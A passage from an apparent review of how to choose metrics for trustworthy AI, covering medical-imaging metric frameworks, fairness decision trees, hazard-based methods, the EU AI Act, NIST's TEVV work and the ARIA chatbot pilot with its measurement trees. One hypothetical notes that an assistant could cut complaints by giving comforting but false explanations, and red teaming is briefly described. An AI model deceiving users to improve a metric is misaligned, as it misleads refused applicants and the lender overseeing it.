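A doctor planning radiotherapy needs exact boundaries, while a biologist tracking moving cells may need only their centres. Both could use the same kind of neural network but should use different metrics.

The answers determine the user's route through the flowcharts, and each flowchart may add a metric to the set. When two metrics are both suitable, a *decision guide* explains the trade-off and the user chooses.

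One of the 21 examples that Maier-Hein and colleagues work through is a program that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. The route goes roughly as follows:

1. The program has to decide whether an image shows cancer, so the task is to label a whole image.
2. There are only two classes, so the user skips the metrics that summarise performance over many classes.
3. The decision to call a woman back should weigh benefits against harms. This leaves two metrics, and the user picks *net benefit*.
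4. Cancer is rare in screening, so the user picks *average precision* instead of the usual AUC.
5. The user wants to compare how well different models estimate risk, so the Brier score joins the set.

Net benefit puts cancers found and false alarms on one scale:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{TP}}{N} - \frac{\text{FP}}{N} \cdot \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Here TP is the number of women with cancer whom the program flags, FP is the number of false alarms, $N$ is the number of women screened, and $t$ is the lowest risk at which a doctor would call a woman back. If $t$ is 2%, finding one cancer justifies up to 49 false alarms. The following hypothetical programs each screen 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer:

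| | Flags nobody | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 0 | 54 | 48 |
| False alarms | 0 | 600 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
| Net benefit per 10,000 women, $t$ = 2% | 0 | 41.8 | 43.9 |
| Net benefit per 10,000 women, $t$ = 1% | 0 | 47.9 | 46.0 |

The program that flags nobody has the highest accuracy and the lowest net benefit. Whether A is better than B depends on $t$, which reflects how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one cancer. The flowchart can supply the formula, but a person has to choose $t$.

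Average precision matters here because only 8% of the women program A flags have cancer, even though it correctly clears 94% of the healthy women. AUC can look excellent in such a case because it doesn't depend on how rare the disease is. To calculate average precision, the evaluator sorts the images from highest to lowest predicted risk, notes at each cancer what share of the images so far show cancer, and averages these shares.

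The last step shows why users also have to read the notes on each metric. According to its note, the Brier score needs careful use when one class is rare. A program that gave every woman in this example a risk of 0.6% would score about 0.006, close to the perfect score of 0, without distinguishing one woman's risk from another's.

The lender could follow nearly the same steps for its classifier, although a loan application isn't an image. It would probably end up with net benefit, AUC and the Brier score. It would learn a lot from these about the quality of its predictions but nothing about leaks of applicants' data, and it could use them to detect unfairness only if it calculated them for each group. Maier-Hein and colleagues stress checking subgroups and robustness, but their flowcharts don't select metrics for either.

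### Have researchers followed it?

Other researchers have recommended the framework. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist for developers, with an instruction to use the framework's definitions and code. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants named the choice of metrics as a key challenge and the framework as an important step towards meeting it.

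There is less evidence that people use the framework. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) examined papers from a leading conference in 2023, the year after the draft framework appeared. Accuracy was still the most common metric for classification, and Dice was the most common for outlining. More than half of the papers reported no measure of uncertainty.

*Metrics or Mirage?* (Urooj, Ul Abdien and Madan, 2026) audits 27 papers on programs that outline polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In one example, a program's outline has a Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, of 0.75 but misses about 36% of the polyp. Only two of the 27 papers report recall, the share of the polyp that the program finds. Only two report HD95, a measure of how far the program's outline is from the correct one, and only one reports a test of whether its improvements could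 be due to chance. When Urooj and colleagues reran five of the programs under the same conditions, which one scored best depended on the metric.

The audit concludes that the framework has not reached this field, because none of four papers published after it adopted HD95 or recall as a main metric. But the audit's own table shows that two of the four report HD95, and no other paper in the sample does. HD95 is also not the framework's default boundary metric. The audit is good evidence that poor habits persist, but the later papers may reflect a little more progress than it concludes.

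People who choose the same metric can still calculate it differently. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (2024) calls the framework the most comprehensive guide to date, but notes that it doesn't explain how to resolve differences in the way software tools extract boundaries. Urooj and colleagues found that HD95 could differ by up to 16 pixels between widely used tools. The framework's reference code helps if everyone uses it. So a complete procedure has to specify how to calculate the metric as well as which metric to use.

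The support for the framework comes from the experts' agreement, the public comments and the worked examples. None of these shows that researchers who follow it end up with better metrics.

### Why the same approach is harder for trustworthiness

The framework covers only four types of task. In each, experts have marked the right answers on the test images, and users broadly agree that the program should reproduce them. Most of the metrics are simple formulas, so researchers can work out their weaknesses in advance, such as Dice's weakness with small lesions. Users with several questions about the same data go through the flowcharts separately for each question.

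The lender's classifier meets some of these conditions, though the lender never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. The assistant meets hardly any. There may be many good ways to explain a refusal, and no expert can mark one as the only right answer.

Agreement is also harder to reach. The median agreement with the framework's individual flowcharts was 93%, whereas no two of the 18 people who chose fairness metrics for a credit model set the same thresholds throughout. More experts wouldn't solve this, because the disagreement is partly about which harms matter most.

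The weaknesses of a language model benchmark often can't be derived from its formula. Researchers discovered the link between BBQ scores and reasoning, for example, only by running dozens of models. Choosing metrics separately for each question also works less well when a method that improves privacy can make a model less fair.

Some parts of trustworthiness meet the conditions. In *Metric Hub*, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to the quality of medical data. They started with 26 properties that a dataset should have, such as completeness and variety, and found that 14 could be assessed mostly with numbers. For these they collected 60 metrics and drew 14 decision trees.

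The tree for measurement accuracy starts with whether a ground truth exists, such as repeated measurements or readings from a more precise instrument. Without one, most accuracy metrics cannot be used. Similarly, a metric of agreement between experts cannot be used if only one expert labelled the data. A computer could do this filtering without making value judgements. People still need to assess the other 12 qualities.

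### Partial procedures

Several other procedures cover some of the steps from describing a system to choosing its metrics. Confiance.ai, listed in the table, is a French research programme on AI for safety-critical industries.

| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees for fairness | the kind of decision and the errors that matter | one fairness metric | whose errors matter most |
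| Goal-question-metric | a goal and a viewpoint | questions, with metrics for each | the goals, and whether the questions are enough |
| Hazard analysis | a description of the system and its users | risks, objectives and metrics | which risks are acceptable |
| Confiance.ai | operating conditions and the people involved | a tree of aspects with metrics | which aspects are relevant |
| Cresswell's six steps | the use and the people it affects | ranked aspects, tests and a record of trade-offs | the ranking and the metrics |

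### Decision trees for fairness

A well-known decision tree comes with Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for bias audits developed at the University of Chicago. In a simplified version of the tree, the user first decides whether they care about who gets selected or who suffers from the system's errors. If they care about errors, they then decide whether the system's action punishes people or helps them. If it punishes them, the errors that matter are the ones that punish people who didn't deserve it.

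For the lender, these are refusals of applicants who would have repaid. The lender then has to choose which people to compare across groups. If it compares everyone it refused, it should measure the share who would have repaid, and the classifier in the earlier example with 1,000 applicants per group passes. If it compares everyone who would have repaid, it should measure the share it refused, and the same classifier fails.

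With the tree, the lender therefore quickly reaches the point where the two metrics conflict, but choosing between them is still a value judgement. The tree is most useful if the lender answers the questions before seeing the results. Otherwise, the lender can choose the branch that leads to the metric it passes.

Following a tree also depends on having the necessary data. To compute either of these metrics, the lender must know which refused applicants would have repaid. A good tree would include a question about whether the lender knows this, as the trees by Becker and colleagues do for ground truth, and would direct lenders who don't to an estimate or another metric.

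### Starting from goals

The software engineer Victor Basili and his colleagues developed the *goal-question-metric* method in the 1980s, partly through work on software errors at NASA. The evaluator first writes down a goal that includes the thing to examine, the purpose, the quality of interest, the viewpoint and the context. The evaluator then derives questions whose answers would show whether the system meets the goal, and finds metrics to answer them.

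One of the lender's goals might be to check the accuracy of the assistant's explanations from the viewpoint of refused applicants who use the online chat. One question is whether each explanation matches the real basis for the refusal, and the metric could be the share of 500 explanations that match it. Another question is whether applicants understand the explanation, and the metric could be the share of 50 applicants who can name the main reason after reading it.

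This method is good at excluding metrics chosen only because they were easy to run, since every metric must help answer a question. The viewpoint from which a goal is written also matters. A goal written from the lender's viewpoint might lead to a metric for how many customers stop complaining, which the assistant could improve by giving comforting but false explanations. But the method cannot detect a missing question, such as whether the explanations are equally good for applicants with poor English.

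Zhou, Finley and colleagues (2022), in *Towards User-Centered Metrics for Trustworthy AI in Immersive Cyberspace*, suggest seven questions specifically for trustworthiness:

1. Which aspects need assessment?
2. Who cares about them most?
3. What is each party's main concern?
4. Who might attack the system?
5. What data are available?
6. How difficult and expensive is the measurement?
7. Will the metric stay valid over time?

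The questions about attackers, data and cost can rule out unsuitable metrics early. For example, a membership inference test needs some records that the evaluator knows were in the training data and others that the evaluator knows were not. The lender won't have these for a language model it rents from another company. Zhou and colleagues warn that even well-chosen metrics are only estimates, and that a developer who optimises for them may lose sight of the system's original purpose. They recommend repeated studies with users as a check.

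Software teams have used goal-question-metric for decades, which shows that it is practical but not that it produces better metric sets for trustworthiness than an experienced evaluator would choose without it.

### Starting from hazards

Safety engineers usually start with what could go wrong. Suppose the lender's assistant could tell an applicant about another customer's debts. The engineer looks for possible causes, such as a search that returns the wrong file or an applicant who pretends to be somebody else. The lender can then measure how often each cause occurs in tests, as well as how often a leak occurs. Measuring causes is especially useful for rare harms, because the search may return the wrong file in dozens of test conversations before one leads to a leak.

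*A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to whole AI systems. The evaluator defines how the system is used and who is involved, analyses the risks, and sets objectives that would reduce each risk to an acceptable level. The evaluator then chooses criteria and metrics for each objective, along with the processes, documents and technical methods needed to meet it. The framework builds on a German catalogue with six aspects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy.

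For fairness, the evaluator must identify groups that might be disadvantaged, determine "an appropriate fairness concept", choose a metric and set an acceptable range for it. Brunner and colleagues give an overview of fairness metrics, but people have to decide which concept is appropriate, and that is the hardest of these steps.

In *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement, also start with a risk analysis. This produces a *risk register*, a list of identified risks and their details. Engineers then build and test the system, and the evaluators specify metrics for the principles that matter in its use. The steps repeat throughout the system's life, so a new risk can lead to a new metric. Levene and colleagues think metrics can help put into practice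 both technical principles, such as robustness, and partly social ones, such as algorithmic fairness. They place accountability in a separate, social category.

An evaluator who starts from hazards can see which ones have no metric, which helps prevent the gaps that appear when an evaluator starts from the available tests. Under the German catalogue, however, the evaluator drops any aspect whose estimated risk is low. This saves effort, but the estimate comes before most of the measurements, so it could be wrong, and it can also become outdated. If the lender drops robustness because applicants have little reason to attack the classifier, it won't notice if private training later makes the classifier easier to fool. A quick test for each dropped aspect would reduce this danger.

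### The Confiance.ai route

*Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) describes the Confiance.ai programme's four-step method. The evaluator first arranges the relevant aspects in a tree, with trustworthiness at the top and specific, measurable qualities at the bottom. The evaluator then chooses a metric or another form of assessment for each of these qualities, converts the results to a common scale from 0 to 1, and combines them into an overall judgement. The step of combining the results was still unfinished in 2023.

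The first two steps determine the metric set. Mattioli and colleagues say that choosing the relevant aspects is difficult because it depends on the system's operating conditions, its intended use and the people involved. The evaluator can use the tree to organise these choices but still has to make them. The programme acknowledges that some of the tree's structure is arbitrary. For example, explainability could go under either ethics or interaction with users.

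In a later version, Awadid and colleagues list six top-level aspects: the quality of data and knowledge, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability, and human control. None has fairness or privacy in its name, though the 2023 tree included both under ethics. These headings may suit the programme's focus on fields such as aviation and defence, but a lender that copied them could easily miss its most important risks.

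The later version lets evaluators use an "expected proof" in place of a metric. For accountability, the lender could require a document that names the person who handles appeals. Where metrics exist, they can be very simple. For example, the lender can measure completeness of data as the share of items that are not missing. If 240 of 12,000 fields are empty in its records, completeness is 98%. It would still be 98% if all 240 empty fields belonged to applicants from group B, so the lender should also calculate it for each group.

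Mattioli and colleagues illustrate the approach with metrics for systems that learn from data. An example like this shows that evaluators can carry out the early steps, but it can't show that the resulting metrics detect more problems than another set would.

### Cresswell's six steps

Cresswell gives practitioners six steps for managing interactions between aspects:

1. Before development, list the relevant aspects and rank them together with developers, users and the people whom the system affects.
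2. Set clear metrics and automate the tests where possible, but also recognise goals that are hard to measure.
3. Consider how the aspects might affect each other.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe any harmful interactions would be.
5. When a change improves one aspect, measure its effect on all the others.
6. If a conflict appears, settle it according to the ranking from the first step.

The main strength of the first step is that it comes before the results are known. Suppose the lender ranks equal treatment above privacy before it tries private training. If accuracy for group B then falls, the lender can't easily decide that privacy was more important all along.

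A ranking alone does not settle every conflict. If the lender always favoured the higher-ranked aspect, it would have to reject a huge gain in privacy to avoid a tiny loss in fairness. It therefore also needs to decide how large a loss it will accept, ideally when it sets the ranking.

The second step matters most for choosing metrics, but it contains the least guidance. Cresswell tells practitioners to set clear metrics but doesn't explain how to pick between, say, demographic parity and equalized odds. The steps work best when the lender has already chosen valid metrics some other way. Cresswell offers the steps as practical advice and says they are not a complete solution.

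### Can language models propose harms and metrics?

Language models can help with the parts of the choice that involve long lists. Prandi and colleagues used one to match benchmark questions to the EU's code of practice. The lender could similarly have a model match its list of harms to the tests in a public catalogue. Its staff would still need to check a sample of the matches and every harm for which the model found no test.

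Farsight, a research tool from 2024, uses a language model to show people developing AI applications what harms those applications might cause. In a study with 42 people, participants became better at identifying possible harms by themselves after using it. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how many real harms the suggestions would have missed.

EvalGen, also from 2024, proposes criteria for judging a language model's output and writes tests for them. The user grades some examples, and the tool selects the tests that agree best with those grades. In a small study with nine practitioners, people changed their criteria as they saw more output. The lender's staff might need to read a few explanations before they realise that one can be accurate but insulting. If so, people should treat even a good automated proposal as a first draft and revise it after looking at real cases.

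A language model could also act as the second team when the lender uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many harms it has missed. But that estimate assumes that the two teams work independently. A model that learned from published lists of risks will tend to repeat them, and so will staff who have read the same lists. The overlap would then be large, and the lender would think its list was more complete than it is.

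### How to test a procedure

A procedure can be usefully tested even without a perfect metric set to compare its results with. One test is to have several evaluators apply it to the same description of a system and see whether they choose the same metrics. If they don't, the procedure leaves more to their judgement than it seems to.

Researchers could also test the procedure by planting 20 flaws in a loan classifier and an assistant, such as extra refusals of older women or a search that sometimes returns the wrong file. Ten teams would choose metrics with the procedure and ten without it, all with the same budget. If the first group's metrics revealed 14 flaws on average and the second group's revealed 9, that would be evidence for the procedure.

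Becker and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale. They used their trees to choose metrics for a set of heart recordings, then calculated the metrics for the original data and for versions with a different balance of sexes, recording devices or diagnoses. This can show whether a chosen metric responds to a known problem. To compare procedures, researchers would also need metric sets that other people chose without the trees.

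An unavoidable weakness of planted flaws is that somebody has to think of them first. They should therefore be planted by people who did not design the procedure, and some should come from records of real incidents.

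## What do laws, standards and public test programmes prescribe?

For most aspects of trustworthiness, no regulator or standards body has set the metrics a lender should use. European law requires the lender to choose metrics and thresholds and to justify them in writing, while NIST mostly publishes methods for designing an evaluation.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, so the lender's classifier is high-risk if the lender uses it in the EU. The requirements for the assistant are lighter, mainly that applicants are clearly told they are talking to a machine.

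Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Other articles cover other aspects of trustworthiness. The "provider" is the company that develops a system or has it developed, in this case the lender.

| Aspect | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | an appropriate level, with the metrics and results stated in the instructions for use | which metrics, and what level is appropriate |
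| Robustness | resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | which faults to test, and how much loss of accuracy to accept |
| Cybersecurity | measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial inputs | how strong the test attacks must be |
| Fairness | a check of the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination | which groups to compare, and with which fairness metric |
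| Human oversight | people who can understand, override and stop the system | how quickly or reliably they must be able to do so |
| Transparency | a "clear and meaningful" explanation for people whom certain decisions harm | how faithful or understandable it must be |

The Act sets no metric or threshold for any of these. Article 15 instead requires the European Commission to work with bodies that specialise in measurement to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

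The Act does regulate how the provider chooses its metrics. Under Article 9, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The technical documentation must also explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for the specific system. These rules should prevent the lender from running ten fairness metrics and then reporting the one it passed. But they don't settle whether the lender should equalise, across groups, the share of refusals that are correct or the share of creditworthy applicants it refuses. Two lenders could choose differently and both give respectable reasons in writing. For credit scoring, the provider normally carries out the required assessment itself, so no outsider has to agree with its reasons before launch.

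The Act is much more exact about the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to count. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. This count is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the model's capability, which nobody can measure directly. Providers must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including attacks on it, but the Act does not set a score that the model must reach.

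A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail for these providers. Providers that follow it define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which levels are acceptable, and run valid and reproducible evaluations. The code also lists the capabilities and tendencies that Prandi and colleagues compared with benchmark questions. Providers largely choose the tests and the acceptable levels themselves. All this applies to the supplier of the lender's language model, which can meet the code without showing that the lender's assistant explains refusals truthfully.

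European standards are meant to supply the technical detail. If a provider follows a "harmonised" standard that the Commission has accepted, the law presumes that its system meets the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the standards weren't ready. For uses such as credit scoring, the duties would then start in December 2027 at the latest. A lender should check the current text of the Act before relying on either date.

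Legislators can require a specific metric. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the ratio of each group's selection rate to that of the most selected group. The city sets no minimum for the ratio, so an employer can comply with a very low one. But applicants can still compare employers, which they couldn't do if each employer chose its own metric.

### When does an updated system need new tests?

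Test results apply only to the system tested. Under the AI Act, a provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a program that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the supplier retrains the program overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces counterfactual explanations. Accuracy stays stable and the supplier insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

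By Ferrario's criterion, a system remains the same if it keeps its function, its list of requirements and its level of trustworthiness. The new constraints and explanations change the emergency program's list of requirements, so it would count as a new system unless the supplier had provided for the changes in advance. The criterion is clear, but its results depend on where the levels begin and end. On Ferrario's earlier toy scale, where the level changes at accuracies of 90% and 70%, an improvement from 89% to 91% would create a new system but a drop from 89% to 71% would not, which is probably the opposite of what a regulator would want.

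A similar problem arises when two versions are in use at the same time. In Ferrario's second example, a vendor offers two airports equally accurate face-recognition systems, one of which is faster and much more expensive. Whether they count as the same system depends on whether speed is a requirement. Ferrario argues that the Act contains no test of its own for such cases and largely leaves them to industry rules or harmonised standards. The lender faces this problem whenever its supplier offers test results from another bank's version of the assistant.

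Ferrario recommends that providers state the intended purpose precisely enough to test and report trustworthiness in a standard format. A purpose such as "supports customers" is hardly testable. If the provider instead wrote "explains to applicants, in English or Spanish, why the classifier refused them", a lender could see that results from an English-only version cover at most half the purpose.

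### Why NIST's outline for a standard names no methods

In the United States, NIST has begun work on a standard for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines the standard. NIST intends to write a full "zero draft" and pass it to a US committee, which can propose it to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. From then on, NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor.

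NIST does not plan to recommend specific methods or give technical detail, because AI and the ways of testing it are changing too quickly. It also points out that systems and their settings vary too much for anything more than a framework. Organisations also test for different reasons, so a company checking whether a product is ready for sale needs different evidence from a customer with one particular use in mind.

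The outline also lists practical limits:

- Nobody can usually prove mathematically how a large model will behave.
- Splitting a system into parts and testing each one works badly when the parts affect each other unpredictably.
- The developer understands the model but not its eventual use, while the user has the opposite problem.
- The number of situations worth testing grows much faster than any budget.
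- Results go out of date.

These are good reasons not to prescribe one test for every chatbot, but they are weaker for the lender's classifier. NIST describes supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, as relatively mature, with well-established methods. *Metrics Reloaded* shows that experts can agree on quite specific recommendations for tasks of this kind. NIST could have prescribed more for such tasks and less for chatbots. It plans to include an appendix that lists methods with the strengths, weaknesses and required inputs of each, which may be the most useful part for anyone choosing metrics.

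The outline does separate four words that people often use interchangeably. The lender's examples are hypothetical.

| Term | NIST's meaning | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | judging, with or without numbers, how far something meets documented criteria | comparing two suppliers of language models |
| Verification | checking that a system matches its specification | confirming that the assistant checks identity before it opens a file |
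| Validation | checking that a system meets the needs of its intended use | finding out whether refused applicants learn the real reason |
| Testing | measuring defined characteristics with a strict, repeatable procedure | sending the assistant the same 200 harmful requests each month |

An assistant can pass verification but fail validation. For example, if the specification only limits explanations to 100 words, an assistant that gives short but false explanations meets it.

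NIST also notes that narrowing a broad quality into something easy to test can make a measurement less valid. For example, an evaluator could survey users about their satisfaction or break satisfaction into small metrics that a program can calculate. The small metrics may be more reliable but less valid, because they leave out part of what satisfaction means. NIST gives a security example too. If an organisation tests only the model, its findings don't reflect the security of the whole system, because they exclude the infrastructure around it. This kind of assessment may never fully cover some heavily debated matters, including certain questions of ethical behaviour.

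The outline's section on documentation comes closest to a rule for choosing metrics. It says evaluators should record what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, how far they generalize, and why they prioritized one objective over another. A lender that did this would have a list of its coverage gaps, but only the ones it knew about.

In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, asks for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. In August 2026, NIST still listed the TEVV standard as an outline, although a companion draft on documenting models and datasets had reached a first public version.

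### The TEVV-Athlon framework

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which NIST released in August 2026, is a more practical proposal. It describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments. NIST intends the method for every type of AI system, from statistical models to agents.

Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives the stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". The lender might go through them like this:

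1. It writes down what it wants to know, for example whether refused applicants get the true reason without seeing anybody else's data.
2. It decides what to measure and prepares the tests.
3. It runs them on 500 conversations and finds 10 false explanations.
4. It looks into the 10 and discovers that all of them were in Spanish, so it launches the assistant in English only.

The finished assessment is called a TEVV-Athlon. It consists of *Events* and *Tools* that the organisation uses to test the system. These produce data on *Blocks*, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. In terms of metric sets, the Blocks come between the raw observations and constructs such as fairness or privacy. An evaluator who has to fill in this middle layer can't go straight from a familiar benchmark to a claim about trustworthiness without leaving a visible gap.

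ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents NIST's draft framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. Marks, who advises companies on risk, welcomes this. In his experience, organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He reports that the draft warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. He also says that NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including real-world tests. For any result, he would ask what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions affected the results, and what it didn't test.

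This flexibility has a drawback that Marks plays down. The TEVV-Athlon itself sets no standard that a system could fail, because each organisation chooses the objectives and measurements and interprets the results. Two banks could follow all four stages conscientiously and end up with entirely different metrics, which a customer or regulator could not compare. That may be acceptable when a bank uses the TEVV-Athlon to make its own decisions, but it is a poor basis for a public claim that a system is trustworthy.

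NIST took comments until October 6, 2026. It asked, among other things, which kinds of evaluation the framework does not cover and whether it works for new types of system. A trial with planted flaws would test the framework's usefulness better than comments would.

### The ARIA pilot

NIST has also run its own evaluation under its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. In its 2024 plan for the programme, NIST argued that existing approaches focus too little on how people interact with AI and act on its output. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe the pilot, ARIA 0.1, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven chatbots for one or more of three scenarios.

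| Scenario | What the chatbot should do | What the scenario stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | discuss a series without giving away the plot | leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | suggest food that fits a person's diet and preferences | risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | help to plan a trip | confident false statements |

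The scenarios let NIST test for leaks without putting real secrets at risk. A chatbot breaks the scenarios' rules if it reveals forbidden information or withholds permitted information, so one that refuses to discuss television at all doesn't get a perfect score.

It's much less clear that the stand-ins are valid. The end of *Friends* probably appears many times in a language model's training data, whereas the lender's assistant would leak a customer's debts because it looked up the wrong file. A model could be good at avoiding the first mistake and bad at avoiding the second. Similarly, a model could handle nut allergies well and still be biased. Justifying the scenarios as proxies would require evidence that applications with better spoiler scores also leak less private data.

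Each application went through up to three kinds of testing. In *model testing*, NIST sent it fixed prompts, three for television, eight for meals and five for travel. In one prompt NIST asked for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for a nut allergy, and in another for a version that was "the more raw, the better". In *red teaming*, people tried to make the chatbot break its rules, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In *field testing*, people used it for an ordinary purpose until they felt they had the information they needed. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that 51 red teamers and 19 field testers gave their opinions in questionnaires.

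Seven annotators then judged the conversations, making 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues, according to NIST (2025). Greenberg and colleagues report 196 annotated sessions, perhaps because they count only those behind the three examples in their paper. Of NIST's 1,582 annotations, 964 concern risk, 65 concern the quality of the content, and only 62 concern the dynamics of the conversation, such as whether it sounded natural. Even if each of those 62 came from a different dialogue, 88% of the dialogues had no annotation about dynamics.

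The annotators also had trouble judging whether the chatbot had broken its rules. In the annotations that NIST labels non-calibrated, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell 111 times. Yes answers therefore made up 29% of the definite answers, compared with 18% in the calibrated annotations (49 yes, 218 no). The two sets may cover different dialogues, so calibration may not explain the whole gap, but a chatbot's measured violation rate evidently depends a lot on how the annotators work.

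### One characteristic, chosen after the tests

NIST combines all this evidence in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). JD Supra's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* describes a plan with ten dimensions, including all seven characteristics of trustworthiness in NIST's risk framework. The ARIA 0.1 pilot produced scores for only one of the seven, "valid and reliable", so a low risk score in the pilot is no evidence that an application is fair or explainable. Some questions touch on safety and privacy through the rules of the scenarios, but they count towards the same single score.

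"Validity" here means how well the chatbot's output meets the requirements of its intended use. This differs from construct validity, which is whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure, and which still has to be demonstrated for ARIA's own scores.

NIST matched the annotators' and testers' questions to this characteristic only after the tests were over, in a step it calls a *crosswalk*, so the score uses questions that happened to be available. It includes field testers' ratings of how helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying the information was, but leaves out their response to "I can rely on the application", although the score is supposed to cover reliability. There may be a good reason to leave it out, since feeling able to rely on an application doesn't show that it behaves reliably, but satisfaction ratings also measure a feeling rather than the application's behaviour.

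Choosing the questions afterwards also lets evaluators pick those that give a convenient result. Nothing suggests that NIST did so, and it had no product to sell. A company that used the same method on its own chatbot would be harder to believe. NIST says the crosswalk can become part of the design phase in future evaluations, which would remove the problem.

### Working through a measurement tree

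A CoRIx score comes from a *measurement tree*, which Greenberg and colleagues define as a set of nested groups with a rule for summarising each one. The individual answers are the leaves. If a node $v$ has children $c_1, \dots, c_k$, its score is

$$s_v = f_v(s_{c_1}, \dots, s_{c_k}),$$

where $f_v$ can be a mean, a maximum, a weighted sum or something more complicated, and can differ from node to node. In the pilot, every score runs from 0 to 10, and higher means more risk.

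Take Application A, a travel planner built on a proprietary language model. In model testing, the annotators' answers produced five scores: 0 for basic functionality, 0 for the quality of the response, 3.00 for rule violations, 0 for out-of-date information and 0.62 for another question about usefulness. Their mean is 0.72. The other two kinds of testing also have a score from the testers themselves:

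| Application A | Annotators | Testers | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | none | 0.72 |
| Red teaming | 3.52 | 2.24 | 2.88 |
| Field testing | 3.06 | 1.67 | 2.36 |

Each branch is the mean of the scores to its left. The overall score is the largest of the three branches:

$$\max(0.72,\ 2.88,\ 2.36) = 2.88.$$

Greenberg and colleagues specify taking the maximum at the top of the tree, and the published numbers for all three examples are consistent with that rule. Taking the mean would have given 1.99 for Application A.

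| | A: travel | B: television | C: meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Mean of the branches, for comparison | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each represents a different application on a different task. The trees also have no margins of error, so Greenberg and colleagues don't use them to rank models.

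Lower in the tree, the pilot combined field testers' opinions by taking the median of the five question scores instead of the mean, and this choice has a surprisingly large effect. Application B's scores were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0, which give a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. With the mean, the field testing branch would fall from 4.29 to about 3.46 and the overall score to 3.55. Red teaming would replace field testing as the worst branch, so the developer might fix something else. Anybody who publishes a tree should also publish its rules, as Greenberg and colleagues do.

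Application C's score of 6.30 comes entirely from the scripted prompts. Real users were fairly content, with a score of 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the users missed problems that the annotators saw, the model handles single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts don't resemble what people really ask about meals. They also note that the high scores come from small samples. Because the top of the tree takes the maximum, a few prompts determine the total, however much other evidence there is. The tree shows the disagreement between the scripted prompts and real users, which a single score of 6.30 would have hidden, and that is probably the best argument for publishing trees.

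Some of the scores look odd. For irrelevant or superfluous information, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and exactly 4.69 each in red teaming. Three chatbots doing different tasks are unlikely to score so alike. There were only 65 annotations of content quality, so the calculation may have filled in a common value wherever an annotation was missing. Whatever the cause, a question on which every application gets the same score can't distinguish them, yet it counts towards the overall scores of Applications A and B.

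Trees also allow a stricter kind of comparison than their top scores do. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if two trees have the same structure and rules, one can count as lower in risk when its score is no higher at any node:

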